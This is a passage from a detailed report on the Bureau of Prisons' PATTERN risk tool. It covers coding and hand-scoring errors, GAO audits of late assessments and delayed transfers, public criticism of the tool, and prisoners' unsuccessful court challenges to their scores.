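NPR's number was a fair count of people whose risk level had changed, but fewer than two in five of them had changed risk group. Calling the old categories "wrong" also goes a little too far, because the provisional version used better data but could not establish anyone's true risk, and equally accurate models can disagree about the same person. The count was also 14 months old by then, and many of the people in it must have left prison.

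The coverage also conflated the coding errors with racial bias. In April, Michigan Public (2022) carried a follow-up that blamed math mistakes and other flaws both for putting thousands of prisoners in the wrong category and for treating them differently partly because of their ethnic backgrounds. The January 2021 review did not break down the 14,170 by race, and later tests found racial gaps in both the faulty and the corrected versions. The two problems are still connected. The ACLU's *PATTERN Public Comment* argues that nobody can settle whether the tool is fair until the Department has dealt with errors and the definition of recidivism.

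In another respect, 14,000 was too low. It leaves out every mistake staff made when scoring people by hand, because the consultants and the Bureau had calculated both sets of risk levels by computer.

### Hand scoring compared with software

The Bureau's research office used a program to calculate PATTERN scores from prison records for the November 2020 population, then compared the resulting risk levels with those that staff had put on file. The levels differed for more than 20 percent of people, or more than 26,000 in a population of about 130,000. The consultants got the same result when they repeated the comparison. The National Institute of Justice did not report how many of those people were in the wrong risk group, or whether staff more often scored people too high or too low.

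The causes were hard to trace because staff had entered only the final risk level into the computer, leaving the answers to each item and the total score on paper. The research office therefore collected a sample of paper files from the Bureau's regional offices. It found that mismatches were more common on complicated items, such as incident reports and programmes, where staff had to count events and apply rules about which ones qualified. Some occurred even on simple items, such as whether a person had a conviction for a sex offence.

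This comparison is similar to the interrater test that the Act requires, but it compares staff members' scores with a program's rather than with each other's. It used the November 2020 population, ten months after staff began scoring people.

To fix this, the Bureau stopped scoring by hand. Its technology office wrote software for everyday use, and the research office kept its own program in a different programming language. The two offices adjusted both until they gave the same results. This is a useful safeguard because an error in one program is likely to make their results differ. But both still depend on the same records, and GAO later found errors in the records of prison programmes.

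Official accounts differ on when the change was complete. The Department of Justice reported that software rescored everyone in April 2021 and that version 1.2-R was in full use by June. The Institute dates full automation to August 2021, and in December it wrote that the Bureau would update each person's score at the next scheduled review. Some hand-scored ratings may therefore have remained in use into the second half of the year.

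### Which score people had in the meantime

| Period | Version in use | Known faults |
|---|---|---|
| January 2020 to early 2021 | 1.2, scored by hand | Misprints, faulty weights, hand-scoring errors |
| Early to mid-2021 | 1.2-R, moving from hand scoring to software | Faulty weights, some hand-scoring errors |
| Mid-2021 to May 2022 | 1.2-R, scored by software | Faulty weights |
| From May 2022 | 1.3, scored by software | Waiting-list mismatch |

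The faulty weights stayed in use for more than 15 months after the Institute made them public. The Department chose to wait until it had consulted the Independent Review Committee and other interested groups and the Attorney General had approved the result. The Institute had hoped to report on a new version by the middle of 2021, but did so only in December. The Department scheduled the switch to the new version for 7 May 2022, a date that also appears on the *PATTERN 1.3 Score Sheets* compiled by NACDL, an association of criminal defence lawyers.

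In January 2021 the Institute argued that the errors had not affected anyone's ability to earn time credits, because the pandemic had kept people from taking part in programmes. But from March 2020 the Bureau had also considered PATTERN scores, among other factors, when deciding whom to send to home confinement because of the pandemic. The January 2021 review mentions this use but does not estimate how many of those decisions the errors could have changed.

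The argument became weaker in January 2022, when the Bureau awarded credits retroactively to the date of the Act, according to the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute. Risk levels now affected when people could leave, and the Bureau was still using the faulty weights. By 5 April it had moved more than 6,100 people to supervised release or prerelease custody. That month the Department of Justice called version 1.2-R "not a viable option for continued use" because it was based on coding errors.

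The Department planned to rescore everyone in May and recalculate their credits. That could help people whom the old weights had wrongly kept in the higher risk group, but it could not undo any extra time they had already spent in prison.

### The waiting-list mismatch

The consultants later examined the Bureau's automated scoring and found one discrepancy. The software counts people waiting for high school equivalency classes as enrolled, but the data behind version 1.3 did not. The National Institute of Justice's *2022 Review and Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment Tool* (2023) reports that this applied to 3,181 of the men (9.7 percent) and 366 of the women (7.2 percent) released in fiscal 2018.

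The mismatch lowers a score by only a few points, so it changes the risk level only of people just above a cut point, such as a man whose general score falls from 40 to 39. The National Institute of Justice reported the mismatch again in August 2024, so the Bureau had left it uncorrected for at least 17 months after the first report.

The Bureau could fix it by scoring these people as not enrolled, but that would raise the scores of people who are waiting for a place through no fault of their own. The consultants could instead refit the model with waiting counted as enrolment, which would keep the Bureau's more generous rule and give it a weight based on evidence.

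### Why the accuracy tests missed the errors

The faulty version had done well in its accuracy tests. This table compares its three-year AUCs with those of version 1.3 for people released in 2014 and 2015.

| Tool | Version 1.2 | Version 1.3 |
|---|---|---|
| General, men | .79 | .784 |
| Violent, men | .78 | .767 |
| General, women | .78 | .773 |
| Violent, women | .77 | .750 |

Version 1.2, which contained the errors, looks slightly better than version 1.3, but the comparison is imperfect. The Bureau had rebuilt the data, and the two samples differ slightly in size (73,701 and 74,375 people). Version 1.2 also had an unfair advantage because its items included events up to the day of release, while version 1.3 used only what the Bureau would have known at the last assessment.

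Nobody would have suspected a problem from the AUCs of version 1.2, because the developers had prepared the test data with the same code as the data they used to build the tool. The programme item therefore counted participation in both datasets, and participation also predicts reoffending. The test correctly showed that the mislabelled items could predict reoffending, but it could not show that the Bureau was scoring something other than what the code counted.

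The AUC also reveals little about individuals. Suppose a new version raises one man's score from 30 to 33 and lowers another's from 33 to 30, and both men later reoffend. The AUC stays the same, because the people who reoffended have the same set of scores as before. But if low risk ends at 32, the first man now needs a warden's permission to use his credits, and the second no longer does.

Comparing whole risk levels would not have exposed the errors either. On the general tool for men, the share of people at each level and the reoffending rate at each level differed by no more than 1 percentage point between versions. The consultants had chosen the new cut points to produce that match.

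### What access this kind of check needs

Someone with only the published score sheet can check its arithmetic, which is sometimes worthwhile. In the corrected sheet for version 1.2, for example, the highest possible points on the violent tool for women add up to 43, but the printed range for high risk stops at 33. That slip is harmless, because anyone above 25 is at high risk anyway. The more serious errors came to light only because the consultants and the Bureau's research office could see much more:

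- the code that turned prison records into items, which showed that "completed" meant "took part"
- the written definitions of the items, without which nobody could have known that the code was wrong
- individual records, which the consultants needed to refit the weights and count the people whose level changed
- the Bureau's own scoring rules and software, which revealed the waiting-list mismatch
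- the answers behind each person's rating, which the Bureau had only on paper in 2020

Individual records contain private information, so outside researchers would probably have to use them under secure conditions. The code and item definitions are less sensitive, and the Department could publish them without the records. If it had done so, outsiders could have found the programme, work and drug-treatment errors by reading them, though they could not have worked out how many people the errors affected.

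Hester and Labrecque were new to the developers' code when they examined it, but version 1.3 is their own work, so a fresh reading of the current code would have to come from someone else.

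## Government audits of the tool in daily use

Correct code and accurate predictions help a prisoner only if the Bureau assesses him on time, keeps his records in order and moves him out when his credits allow it. GAO examined these steps in two audits, one published in January 2026 on assessments, programmes and credits, and one in February 2026 on moves to halfway houses and home confinement.

### Design of the January audit

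The auditors obtained SENTRY records for the 139,896 sentenced people in federal prisons on 30 March 2024, and followed them to the end of that year. They checked whether assessments were done on time for the 57,902 people in this group who had entered prison since 1 June 2022, shortly after version 1.3 came into use. They also visited four prisons, where they interviewed staff and 16 prisoners and read those prisoners' files.

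The records give national figures but omit anyone who entered after June 2022 and left before the end of March 2024, so the audit covers few people with very short sentences. The interviews can help explain why something went wrong but not how often, because GAO picked the prisons for variety and spoke to only four prisoners at each. GAO does not list recalculating scores among its methods, so the audit was unlikely to catch an error in, for example, a prisoner's criminal history points.

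### Late assessments

The Bureau completed about 75 percent of first risk assessments within its 28-day deadline. It completed most of the other 14,515 within 60 days, but 38 people never had one. Staff at all four prisons blamed the office that calculates each person's prison term. Staff need that calculation before they can assess anyone, and the office has up to 60 days to produce it for sentences over 18 months. The auditors did not test this explanation. Prisoners do not lose credits when their first assessment is late, because the Bureau backdates the credits.

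A prisoner can lose credits if his reassessment is late. The Act generally requires a reassessment every year, and the Bureau of Prisons met that limit for 99.6 percent of first reassessments. The Bureau's own schedule is stricter, requiring one every 180 days, or every 90 days for people in their last year in custody. It completed 70 to 79 percent of first risk and needs reassessments on that schedule, and a smaller share of later ones.

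The yearly limit is therefore a weak standard. Suppose the 29-year-old man in the worked score turns 30 the day after an assessment. His age now puts him at low risk, but the Bureau treats him as medium risk until it reassesses him, which could take six months on its own schedule and a year under the Act. He then needs a second low rating before he earns credits at the faster rate, and he loses 5 days of credit for every 30 days of delay.

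People in their last year have the least time to make up a delay. When the Bureau missed the 90-day deadline for their first reassessment, it was most often 61 to 90 days late, as would happen if staff had left them on the 180-day schedule. Staff told GAO that SENTRY does not show when someone should switch to the 90-day schedule, and that they work out the next date by hand. They also described cases in which they pressed the assessment button and the system recorded nothing. Bureau officials said they had since fixed most of these faults.

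In its March 2023 audit, GAO could not measure whether staff did assessments on time, because the Bureau had no reliable data on when they did them. The Bureau has since corrected the data problem.

### What staff and prisoners know about the score

Some case managers could explain which actions would change a prisoner's score, but others said they did not fully understand it. One staff member did not know what went into the score. Several said automation had left them unfamiliar with the details. Staff at one prison wrongly believed that credits depended on how many course hours a person completed.

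Prisoners had similar trouble. Fourteen of the 16 knew their risk level, but some had learned it from other prisoners or their own research. One said his case manager could not explain the score on his paperwork. Another said his case manager told him he could lower his score only by getting older. That advice would be wrong for the man in the worked example, because one more programme that counts toward the score would bring him down to low risk. Twelve of the 16 said their review meetings lasted 5 to 10 minutes, which leaves little time to go through 15 items.

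Bureau officials gave GAO two reasons for not having the competence test that the Act requires: staff already knew their jobs, and automation had made a test unnecessary. The interviews contradict the first reason. The second is partly right, since software has replaced the hand scoring that caused so many errors. But staff still enter the records that the software uses, recommend programmes and advise prisoners on how to reach a lower risk level, so a useful test today would cover those tasks instead of arithmetic.

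### Programmes, records and waiting lists

Few of the Bureau's courses lower the score. In August 2025 it had 48 approved recidivism reduction programmes and 73 productive activities, which are meant to keep lower-risk people occupied and at low risk. GAO counts 10 programmes and one activity that lower the score, but its list of programmes marks 15 as doing so. The extra five are literacy classes, apprenticeships, vocational training, certification courses and prison industry jobs, which probably count through the education and work items instead of the item for completed programmes.

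Anger management is not among the 15, although the Bureau recommends it to people with an anger problem. A prisoner can therefore take every course that staff recommend without changing his score. Some adult education classes do lower the score, although the Bureau does not classify them as recidivism reduction programmes or productive activities. The mismatch may arise partly because PATTERN's weights are based on people released by 2015, and the Bureau has added and dropped programmes since then.

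A prisoner may also wait years for a place. Ten of the 16 prisoners had been on a waiting list for more than two years. Staff blamed shortages of teachers and classrooms, and lockdowns that could stop classes for weeks. Bureau officials also said they save some programmes for the end of a sentence. Across the whole prison population, 23 percent completed no programme or activity from 2022 to 2024, and nearly half of those had been in prison for at least three years. Prisoners can still earn credits while they wait, but the wait postpones the lower score that would let a medium-risk prisoner use them.

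The auditors could not calculate a national waiting time, because some departments kept their lists on paper. Participation records were also unreliable. The auditors found 97 programmes and activities with a single participant, including a residential drug programme designed for groups. Officials said many of these entries were probably left over from a person's previous prison. According to one prisoner's file, he waited over 200 days for a course lasting six to nine months, then started and completed it on the same day.

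These errors probably affect the score less than they seem to, because PATTERN counts completed programmes and GAO judged the completion records generally accurate. Inaccurate records of refusals matter more for credits, because a prisoner who declines a recommended programme should stop earning them. Staff at one prison generally did not record refusals, partly because they did not want people to lose credits. Staff elsewhere recorded them after having the prisoner sign a form. Two people who declined the same programme could therefore earn different amounts of credit depending on their prison.

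### The needs assessment

Staff use SPARC-13 to choose which programmes to recommend. Two senior Bureau officials assembled the tool in a few months in 2019. The National Institute of Justice published the first validation, *2023 Review and Validation of the Federal Bureau of Prisons Needs Assessment*, in September 2024. The consultants were Duwe, Hamilton and Kigerl, the original developers of PATTERN. They used records on 142,359 people whom the Bureau had assessed by the end of fiscal 2021, and interviewed a small number of staff.

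Five of the 13 areas use questionnaires whose answers add up to a score, so the consultants could test them statistically. They checked whether the questions in each questionnaire consistently measured a single thing and worked the same way for men and women and for different racial groups.

| Questionnaire | Met the standards |
|---|---|
| Anger | Yes |
| Childhood trauma | Yes |
| Family | No |
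| Antisocial peers | No |
| Antisocial thinking | No |

The three questionnaires that failed do not accurately measure the needs they are supposed to, at least among federal prisoners. A "yes" for antisocial peers may not mean the person's friends are a problem, and a difference between racial groups may come from the questions themselves. The Bureau had taken the questionnaires from earlier research on other populations. Staff also pointed out that prisoners answer some sensitive questions on computers in shared living areas, where they may be less candid.

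Passing these tests does not show that a need is related to crime. The consultants had no rearrest records, so they checked whether people with each need also had higher PATTERN risk levels. They found associations only for anger, antisocial thinking, education, substance use and work, and all were small. The trauma questionnaire passed the measurement tests, but its yes-or-no result was not associated with risk level. The associations they did find are weak evidence of a link to crime, because PATTERN has its own items for education, drug treatment and work courses, and this overlap produces some of the association.

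The Bureau also does not repeat the questionnaires to see whether a person has changed. Instead, its software checks for a completed programme and signs such as new incident reports. Someone who finishes a course on antisocial thinking can therefore have that need removed from his record even if his thinking has not changed.

Few people were in courses that matched their needs. The rate was highest for substance use, at 11 percent of those with the need, and no other area reached 9 percent. Bureau officials objected that the figures appeared to cover a single day and that participation over a quarter or a year would be higher. This is a fair objection, especially for programmes that the Bureau schedules near release, but a count over a longer period would need the participation records that GAO found unreliable.

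The National Institute of Justice made 10 recommendations, including rating needs as high, medium or low, checking whether different staff reach the same result, repeating the key questionnaires, and eventually combining SPARC-13 with PATTERN. In January 2025 the Federal Bureau of Prisons agreed with many of them in principle, subject to funding and practicality. In January 2026 the Bureau's published list of reviews showed no later validation of SPARC-13, although the Act requires one every year.

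### Petitions from people at higher risk

The January audit also shows that a medium or high rating makes it hard to use credits. From February 2023 to February 2025, the Bureau received 304 petitions to apply credits and approved 36 (12 percent), all from people at medium risk. About 25,000 people at medium or high risk were eligible to earn credits at the end of 2024, so very few petitioned. Only half of the 16 prisoners clearly knew that they could petition. One said his warden had told him that nobody at medium or high risk would be approved.

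Bureau policy sets conditions that the Act does not spell out. A petitioner needs three years without a disciplinary finding and, if staff assigned him a residential programme, must have completed at least one in the past five years. The man in the worked score had a minor incident report eight months ago, so he would have to wait more than two years to qualify. In practice, a false positive on PATTERN usually prevents a person from using his credits until his risk level falls.

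### Why people with enough credits stayed in prison

A low rating does not guarantee an early move. The Bureau uses the first 365 days of credit to start supervised release earlier and the rest for time in a halfway house or home confinement. It applied every day of credit towards supervised release for 98 percent of the 12,637 people who could have started it between April and December 2024.

It did much worse with halfway houses and home confinement. GAO's *Bureau of Prisons* (2026), the February audit, repeats the January finding that the Bureau had not applied all the credits of 71 percent of the 29,934 people who had earned enough to move in those nine months. The figures in the January audit give this breakdown:

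| Situation on 31 December 2024 | People | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Had moved, with all credits applied | 8,744 | 29% |
| Had moved, but later than their credits allowed | 5,107 | 17% |
| Still in prison | 16,083 | 54% |

Everyone in the table had either been at minimum or low risk in two consecutive assessments or won a petition. They had already met the risk requirement, so a more accurate tool would not have led to their earlier release.

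The 71 percent figure is a share of people, and the audits do not report how long the delays were. Someone whose credits allowed a move on 20 December and who left in early January counts as still in prison, just like someone who had waited since April. BOP Reform's *Following the Law Is Not Decarceration* (2026) also warns against treating all 21,190 cases as Bureau errors. Some people had detainers, which are requests from another authority to take custody of them, and the Bureau could not tell GAO how many.

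Part of the delay came from the Bureau's planning rules. Until October 2024, staff began the paperwork 17 to 19 months before a person's projected release date. Suppose a man had 10 months of credit for a halfway house, and the Bureau would also give him the full 12 months that the Second Chance Act allows. He could leave prison 22 months before his release date, but his case manager would not start the paperwork until at least three months after that. Staff now count back from the date a person could leave prison, taking into account credits the person is likely to earn. The audit data run only to December 2024, so they cannot show whether the new rule works.

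Staff also had too little time for the paperwork, because the Bureau often sent case managers to fill in as guards. The auditors interviewed 37 halfway-house residents for the February audit, and 17 reported a delayed transfer. Fifteen of those blamed their case managers, and three said they had been told that no bed was free. The group is too small to represent everyone, and it leaves out people still waiting in prison.

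Staff at all four prisons called the bed shortage the main reason people could not use their full credits, but officials at the Bureau's halfway-house branch denied that there was a significant national backlog. The February figures help reconcile these accounts. In September 2024 the Bureau was using 91 percent of its contracted halfway-house beds nationally, but 57 of the 149 halfway houses were at least 95 percent full. A free bed in another state is of limited use to someone who needs to find a job and a home in his own community. Home confinement was at 121 percent of its contracted places.

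Section 3624 of the criminal code requires the Bureau's director to ensure enough places in prerelease custody for everyone eligible. Officials told GAO that they generally start with the budget and then determine how many places it can fund. They had not calculated how many they needed. In August 2025 they could not say how many people in prison were already overdue for transfer, because the eligibility dates were in individual files and finding them could have meant reading tens of thousands of records.

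The Bureau also paid halfway houses late about 70 percent of the time in fiscal 2023 and 2024, and one operator said that some had become reluctant to bid for new contracts. Meanwhile, demand for places is growing as people build up more credits. The 2022 cut points probably add to that demand because they put more men in the lower risk group.

### What the Bureau has done since

In July 2025 the Bureau set up a task force to correct transfer dates by hand. In August the Bureau of Prisons (2025) announced that the team had begun with people already in halfway houses who could move to home confinement, which would free beds for people still in prison. The Bureau also gave all staff a training video on how to read the dates and check eligibility.

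The Bureau has taken longer to improve its software. It launched a dashboard in January 2026 to track programmes, but the dashboard draws on the records that the auditors had found inaccurate. A more important application would reassess everyone's risk and needs each month and record changes such as a completed programme. It would largely end late reassessments. The Bureau first planned to introduce it in September 2023, then lost key staff. In December 2025 officials said they would start work on it only after replacing SENTRY with a new database, CICLOPS. They expected to finish that replacement in September 2026, so the application will be at least three years late.

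The First Step Act office, announced that month, has staff in Washington and at the sentence-computation centre in Grand Prairie, Texas. The Bureau of Prisons lists training, compliance monitoring and programme evaluation among the office's duties, but not testing staff competence.

The Bureau accepted all six recommendations from the January audit and reported its progress in July 2026. GAO still lists all six as open:

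| Recommendation | What the Bureau reported | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Keep accurate programme records | Improved the dashboard and began standardising some codes | Accurate participation, refusal and waiting-list records for every programme |
| Collect standard data on people without prison jobs, and monitor it (two recommendations) | Was planning new codes for use after the move to CICLOPS | The data and the monitoring |
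| Make accurate release dates easy to find | Reviews each person's case | Dates that staff can look up without a case review |
| Apply policies consistently | Required a committee at every prison and was setting up the new office | A process for checking consistency |
| Have staff demonstrate competence | Posted slides and videos and was preparing a required course | A way for staff to show what they know |

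The seven recommendations from the February audit were also open in August 2026, when GAO was waiting for the Bureau's formal response. The two it had marked as priorities were to monitor whether people move on time and to fix the late payments. As of March, Congress had not acted on the proposal to extend the lapsed annual report.

NOTUS's *Bureau of Prisons Wastes Millions Holding Inmates It Could Transfer* reports the Bureau's claim that it now consistently transfers people in line with the credits they have earned. This may be true, since the audit data end before the task force began. But the Bureau could not tell the auditors how many people were overdue for transfer, and it has not yet shown them that it can track the dates needed to prove its claim.

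## Public comment, journalism and court challenges

Unlike GAO's auditors, who could ask the Bureau for prisoners' records, lawyers, advocates and reporters have had to work from what the Department publishes, mainly the score sheets, the cut points and the tables in the yearly reviews. They were able to use these to rebuild the tool, find faults in its design and get a few of them changed. Prisoners have used the same documents to dispute their own ratings, with far less success.

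### The 2019 consultations

The first listening sessions took place in April 2019, three months before the Department published the tool, so speakers could only describe the tool they wanted. Their statements are in the National Institute of Justice's *Stakeholder Statements Submitted in Response to NIJ’s First Step Act Listening Sessions* (2019). Jessica Jackson of #cut50, a campaign to reduce imprisonment, asked the Department to publish every item, its weight and the threshold for each risk level, and to have a third party validate the tool. She said that age at first arrest, for example, carries racial disparity and should count for less.

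Vikrant Reddy and Jeremiah Mosteller of the Charles Koch Institute, a libertarian-leaning organisation, supported risk tools because most research suggests that the tools assess risk better than unaided people do. Their notes also list studies with contrary findings. They attached conditions, including full disclosure of the items and weights, frequent retests and regular retraining of staff. They also warned that a criminal record predicts less as it gets older.

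The Department of Justice's July 2019 report gave the risk tool's items, weights and thresholds. Nearly 175 comments arrived over the next 45 days, and eight organisations spoke at two more sessions in September. In its January 2020 update, the Department answered the main criticisms one by one.

One criticism relied on a working model of PATTERN posted online, which seemed to show that prisoners could not move to a lower risk level during their sentences. The Department replied that the Independent Review Committee had found errors in the model, and published its own examples. In one, a 25-year-old man starts a five-year drug sentence with 57 points (high risk). If he completes everything available and stays out of trouble, he leaves with 21 points (low risk). With a more ordinary record of residential drug treatment, three programmes, one work course and two minor incidents, he leaves with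 32 points, just above the low band at that time.

The examples show that a prisoner could move down, but they also give the critics some support. The model prisoner lost 36 points, 14 of them by getting older. To lose another 20, he had to earn a high school equivalency diploma and complete residential drug treatment, at least 11 programmes and two work courses, all within five years.

### What the Department changed in January 2020

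The Department removed two items, age at first arrest and voluntary surrender. It also made two additions in response to requests for more factors that prisoners could change.

The first was a pair of measures of the time since a person's last incident reports. In version 1.2, a man with a recent serious report could get 9 points from them on the general tool, while a man with a clean record got none. New prisoners have no reports from their current sentence, so these measures cannot lower a prisoner's score below where it started and only let it fall gradually after misconduct has raised it.

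The second addition was more useful to prisoners. The item for completed programmes now counted several psychology treatment programmes, a drug education course and the faith-based Life Connections Program as well. The Department also merged vocational courses and prison industry jobs into one work item. The jobs had previously counted only for women.

Public comment and the Independent Review Committee both contributed to these changes. The committee discussed improvements with officials in October 2019 and recommended the final set to the Attorney General in November. Its private access to officials may have mattered as much as the 175 public comments.

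The Department also tested the critics' claim that counting violations of supervised release would hurt Black and Hispanic people, because officers were more likely to send them back to prison. Among people released from 2009 to 2015, a violation was the only recorded recidivism for 7.9 percent of white people, 7.3 percent of Black people and 7.5 percent of Hispanic people. Leaving violations out would therefore have slightly widened the gap between Black and white reoffending rates. The Department concluded that counting violations did not increase racial disparity, but it did not account for the 13.8 percent rate in its table for Asian and Native American people combined.

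The Department rejected two major requests. It refused to count only convictions as recidivism because the Bureau estimated that half of the reconviction data was missing. It also refused to release the data behind the tool because states and localities supply arrest records on condition that the Department does not pass them on. Instead, it promised to pay outside researchers to retest PATTERN. Those researchers, Hester and Labrecque, soon found the coding errors.

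### NPR's report and three views of the tool

In January 2022 NPR brought the tool's problems to a national audience with *Flaws plague a tool meant to help low-risk federal prisoners* (WUNC). The story drew on the review that the National Institute of Justice had published just before Christmas, including the racial gaps and the 14,000 changed risk levels. It got critics and the Department to respond in public to problems the review had already reported.

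The story also wrongly reported that only people at minimum or low risk could qualify for the programmes, which are open to people at every risk level. A medium-risk prisoner who believed the story might have seen no reason to enrol in the courses that could lower his score.

A spokeswoman told NPR that Attorney General Merrick Garland wanted officials to examine the tool for racial bias and to be more open about how it works. She mentioned new cut points as one option, and Garland approved them three months later. The Justice Department was already considering the change, so NPR's story may have added pressure but did not prompt it.

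The people NPR interviewed disagreed about what to do with the tool. Aamra Ahmad of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) said no technical fix could make it safe and fair, and urged the Department to suspend the tool until the Department could deal with the problems. But because the Act has no fallback rule, suspending it would hurt people now rated minimum or low risk, including many Black prisoners.

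Patricia Richman, who works on national policy for the federal public defenders, called a risk tool "just a series of policy decisions". The events of 2022 largely support her. Garland moved about 11 percent of men into the lower risk group without changing any weights. Officials also chose to predict arrests and to use the worse of two scores. But the tool is more than policy decisions, because the weights come from data, and people with higher scores do reoffend more often.

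Melissa Hamilton, a law professor at the University of Surrey, thought PATTERN might be worth saving because the alternative was the "gut instinct" of people with biases of their own. Her argument is reasonable, but the Department's reviews do not test it, because they compare PATTERN only with earlier versions and other tools, and not with prison staff's judgment of the same prisoners.

### The September 2022 statements

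The Department held two more sessions in September 2022, four months after version 1.3 came into use. The National Institute of Justice's *Stakeholder Statements Submitted in Response to the Department of Justice’s Continued Review* (2022) contains nine submissions, most of them critical. But Matthew DeMichele of RTI International, a research organisation, praised the tool's accuracy, saw little evidence of biased prediction and commended the consultants who had found the coding errors. He thought the Department should now find out whether the score helped staff make better decisions. He also questioned whether the tool needed a separate violent scale, since he suspected the general scale predicted violent arrests about as well.

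Several groups asked for a decay factor, which would make old convictions count for less over time. PATTERN keeps a person's criminal history points from sentencing throughout the prison term. Richman cited a 60-day sentence for petty theft that still adds to a prisoner's score 12 years later. A judge sentencing someone for a new crime would ignore a sentence of that length if it was more than ten years old.

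Decay could change scores substantially. In the worked score, a single step down on criminal history would take 8 points off the man's 41 and put him at low risk. It is less certain that decay would make the tool more accurate. The age item already lowers scores as time passes, so some of the effect might be counted twice. Some of the research behind the idea also concerns people who stayed out of trouble in the community, and years in prison may not be equally good evidence of lower risk. The consultants could test this by refitting the model with the age of each conviction included.

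The critics also objected to the points for misconduct, because prisons differ in how readily they punish it. Liz Komar of The Sentencing Project, an advocacy group, compared three maximum-security prisons. Thomson recorded about 228 incident reports for every 100 prisoners, Allenwood 121 and Coleman I 80. Some of the difference may arise because the prisons hold different kinds of people, but a prisoner at Thomson may also get points for behaviour that staff at Coleman would handle informally. One serious incident can also add points under several items, including the one for past violence.

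Richman noted that under the work item, a prisoner who worked for ten years as a janitor would apparently get no reduction, while a single day in a prison industry job counts as a completed work course.

Gerchick and Buskey, writing for the ACLU, used the score sheet to show that no man under 26 can be rated minimum risk. His age adds 35 points on the general tool, and he can subtract at most 22, leaving 13. Their arithmetic is right, but the consequences are small, because a score of 13 is low risk and the same credit rules apply to low and minimum risk.

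### Mistakes by outsiders

Outsiders also misread the published figures. The Urban Institute, a research organisation, concluded from an early count that PATTERN overstated risk. In that count, only 4.5 percent of high-risk people had a new arrest between July 2019 and September 2020. The Brennan Center's brief, which the National Institute of Justice reprinted with the statements, cites the same count. But the count covered at most 14 months, while PATTERN predicts reoffending over three years. Of the high-risk men released in fiscal 2019, 77.5 percent reoffended within three years.

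In her statement, Hamilton gives false positive rates of 70 percent for the men's violent tool and 78 percent for the women's, and concludes that the designers preferred false positives to false negatives. Her figures appear to be the share of people rated higher risk who had no violent rearrest, which is usually large when the predicted event is rare. A false positive rate is usually defined as the share of people with no violent rearrest who were rated higher risk. By that definition, the women's violent tool has a low false positive rate, and its false negative rate is high because it misses most of the women who have a violent rearrest. Hamilton also makes the wider point that the cut points are a choice and the Department could make a different one, which does not depend on these figures.

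In January 2022 Hamilton also told a House subcommittee that she had found statistical and textual errors in the Institute's latest review. She asked for anonymised data so that independent researchers could check the consultants' results, as the consultants had checked the developers' results.

### What became of the 2022 requests

The table sets the main requests beside later events.

| Request | What happened | Outcome |
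|---|---|---|
| Count convictions, not arrests | The Bureau began a project on reconviction data in 2023, but the August 2024 review still counted arrests | Left open |
| Stop counting technical violations | The August 2024 review still counted every return to custody | Not adopted |
| Set more generous cut points | The general cut points had moved in April 2022, and the August 2024 review used the same ones | No further change |
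| Make old convictions count for less | Version 1.3 has no decay factor | Not adopted |
| Reward programmes and work more, and penalise misconduct less | Version 1.3 keeps the same points | Not adopted |
| Release the data to researchers | The Department had refused in 2020, and the 2024 review gives counts by group but no individual records | Rejected in 2020 |
| Let prisoners see and challenge their scores | The time-credit regulations still had no specific procedure in August 2026 | Not adopted |
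| Have outsiders evaluate the needs assessment | PATTERN's original developers published a validation in September 2024 | Adopted |

The requests about items and points would have required a new version of the tool, and the Department has not replaced version 1.3. Richman complained at the session that the Department was still in "listening mode" after more than three years of detailed comments. She asked for a published proposal with specific tasks and due dates.

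Critics disputed the Department's claim that it lacked the data on convictions. Richman pointed out that the United States Sentencing Commission had repeatedly reported reconviction rates for large groups of released people. Researchers can therefore measure reconviction, but the records may still be too incomplete to set the weights of a tool that affects release.

### The Bureau's grievance process

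A prisoner who thinks his own score is wrong has to start inside the Bureau. Judge Nelson, in *Dempster v. Salmonson*, a 2025 decision of the federal court in Oregon, sets out the four steps:

1. an informal complaint to prison staff (form BP-8)
2. a formal complaint to the warden (BP-9)
3. an appeal to the Bureau's regional office (BP-10)
4. an appeal to its central office (BP-11)

If the Bureau misses a deadline, the prisoner may treat that as a refusal and go on to the next step. Courts generally expect him to finish all four steps before he files a case. The process can be slow even when the Bureau decides quickly. James Dempster signed his regional appeal on 10 February 2025. The regional office received it on 10 April and refused it three days later. Nelson could not tell why it had taken two months to arrive.

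### Two petitions that failed

Prisoners usually bring these cases as petitions for habeas corpus, which ask a judge to decide whether the government is holding someone unlawfully. Dempster was serving 46 months for having a gun when the law prohibited him from possessing one. He had earned 260 days of credit, but the Bureau would not apply it because it had rated him high risk and later medium risk. He objected to one item on the score sheet, which counted his offence as violent. He argued that possessing a gun is not a violent crime, and asked the court to order the Bureau to rescore him and apply his credits.

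Nelson denied the petition in September 2025 on three grounds. First, she held that section 3625 of the criminal code, which bars courts from reviewing the Bureau's decisions about individual prisoners under certain other sections, covers PATTERN scores. Second, Dempster had skipped the final appeal because he expected to lose it. Third, his claim would have failed even if he had completed that appeal, because the Bureau has discretion to define violent offences for the score. The Supreme Court decision he relied on concerned attempted robbery under a different law.

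The first ground matters most for other prisoners because it would block a petition even from someone who had completed every appeal. It depends on treating the score as a decision under sections 3621 and 3624. Another judge could conceivably disagree, because the duty to assign each prisoner a risk level is in section 3632. But the rulings cited in Nelson give little reason to expect that. In April 2025, for example, a federal court in Washington State held that it had no jurisdiction over a claim that the Bureau had miscalculated a score.

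The opinion does not give Dempster's total score, so readers cannot tell whether removing the item would have put him at low risk. In the Department's 2020 examples, a violent current offence added 5 points to a man's general score. Removing those points would put a man just above the cut point at low risk but would not help most others.

Ivoree Tinsley was serving 70 months for gun and drug offences and had earned 200 days of credit by May 2024, but the Bureau had rated him high risk three times in a row. Without disputing any item in his risk assessment, he argued that the Bureau had denied him a meaningful chance to lower his risk level and was misreading the Act by withholding his credits. He relied on *Loper Bright*, a 2024 Supreme Court decision that stopped courts from deferring to an agency's reading of a law merely because the law is ambiguous.

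The U.S. District Court for the District of Maryland dismissed Tinsley's petition in October 2025. It found the law unambiguous because Congress itself had written the requirement of a minimum or low rating, so Tinsley's objection was to the Act rather than to the Bureau. The court's account omits the exception for people whose petitions a warden approves, although Tinsley had mentioned it. The court also did not examine whether the points on the score sheet give high-risk prisoners the meaningful opportunity to lower their rating that the Act requires, which advocates had questioned since 2019.

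Prisoners have had more success disputing credits than scores. A judge ordered the Bureau to recalculate Dustin Chase's credits for the 19 months before he reached Lompoc. Nelson cites a March 2025 California ruling that the Bureau has no discretion to withhold credits from someone it has already found eligible to use them. Under these rulings, a court can make the Bureau give a prisoner the benefits of a low rating, but a prisoner whose rating is wrongly high may never qualify for them.

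### What publication does for one prisoner

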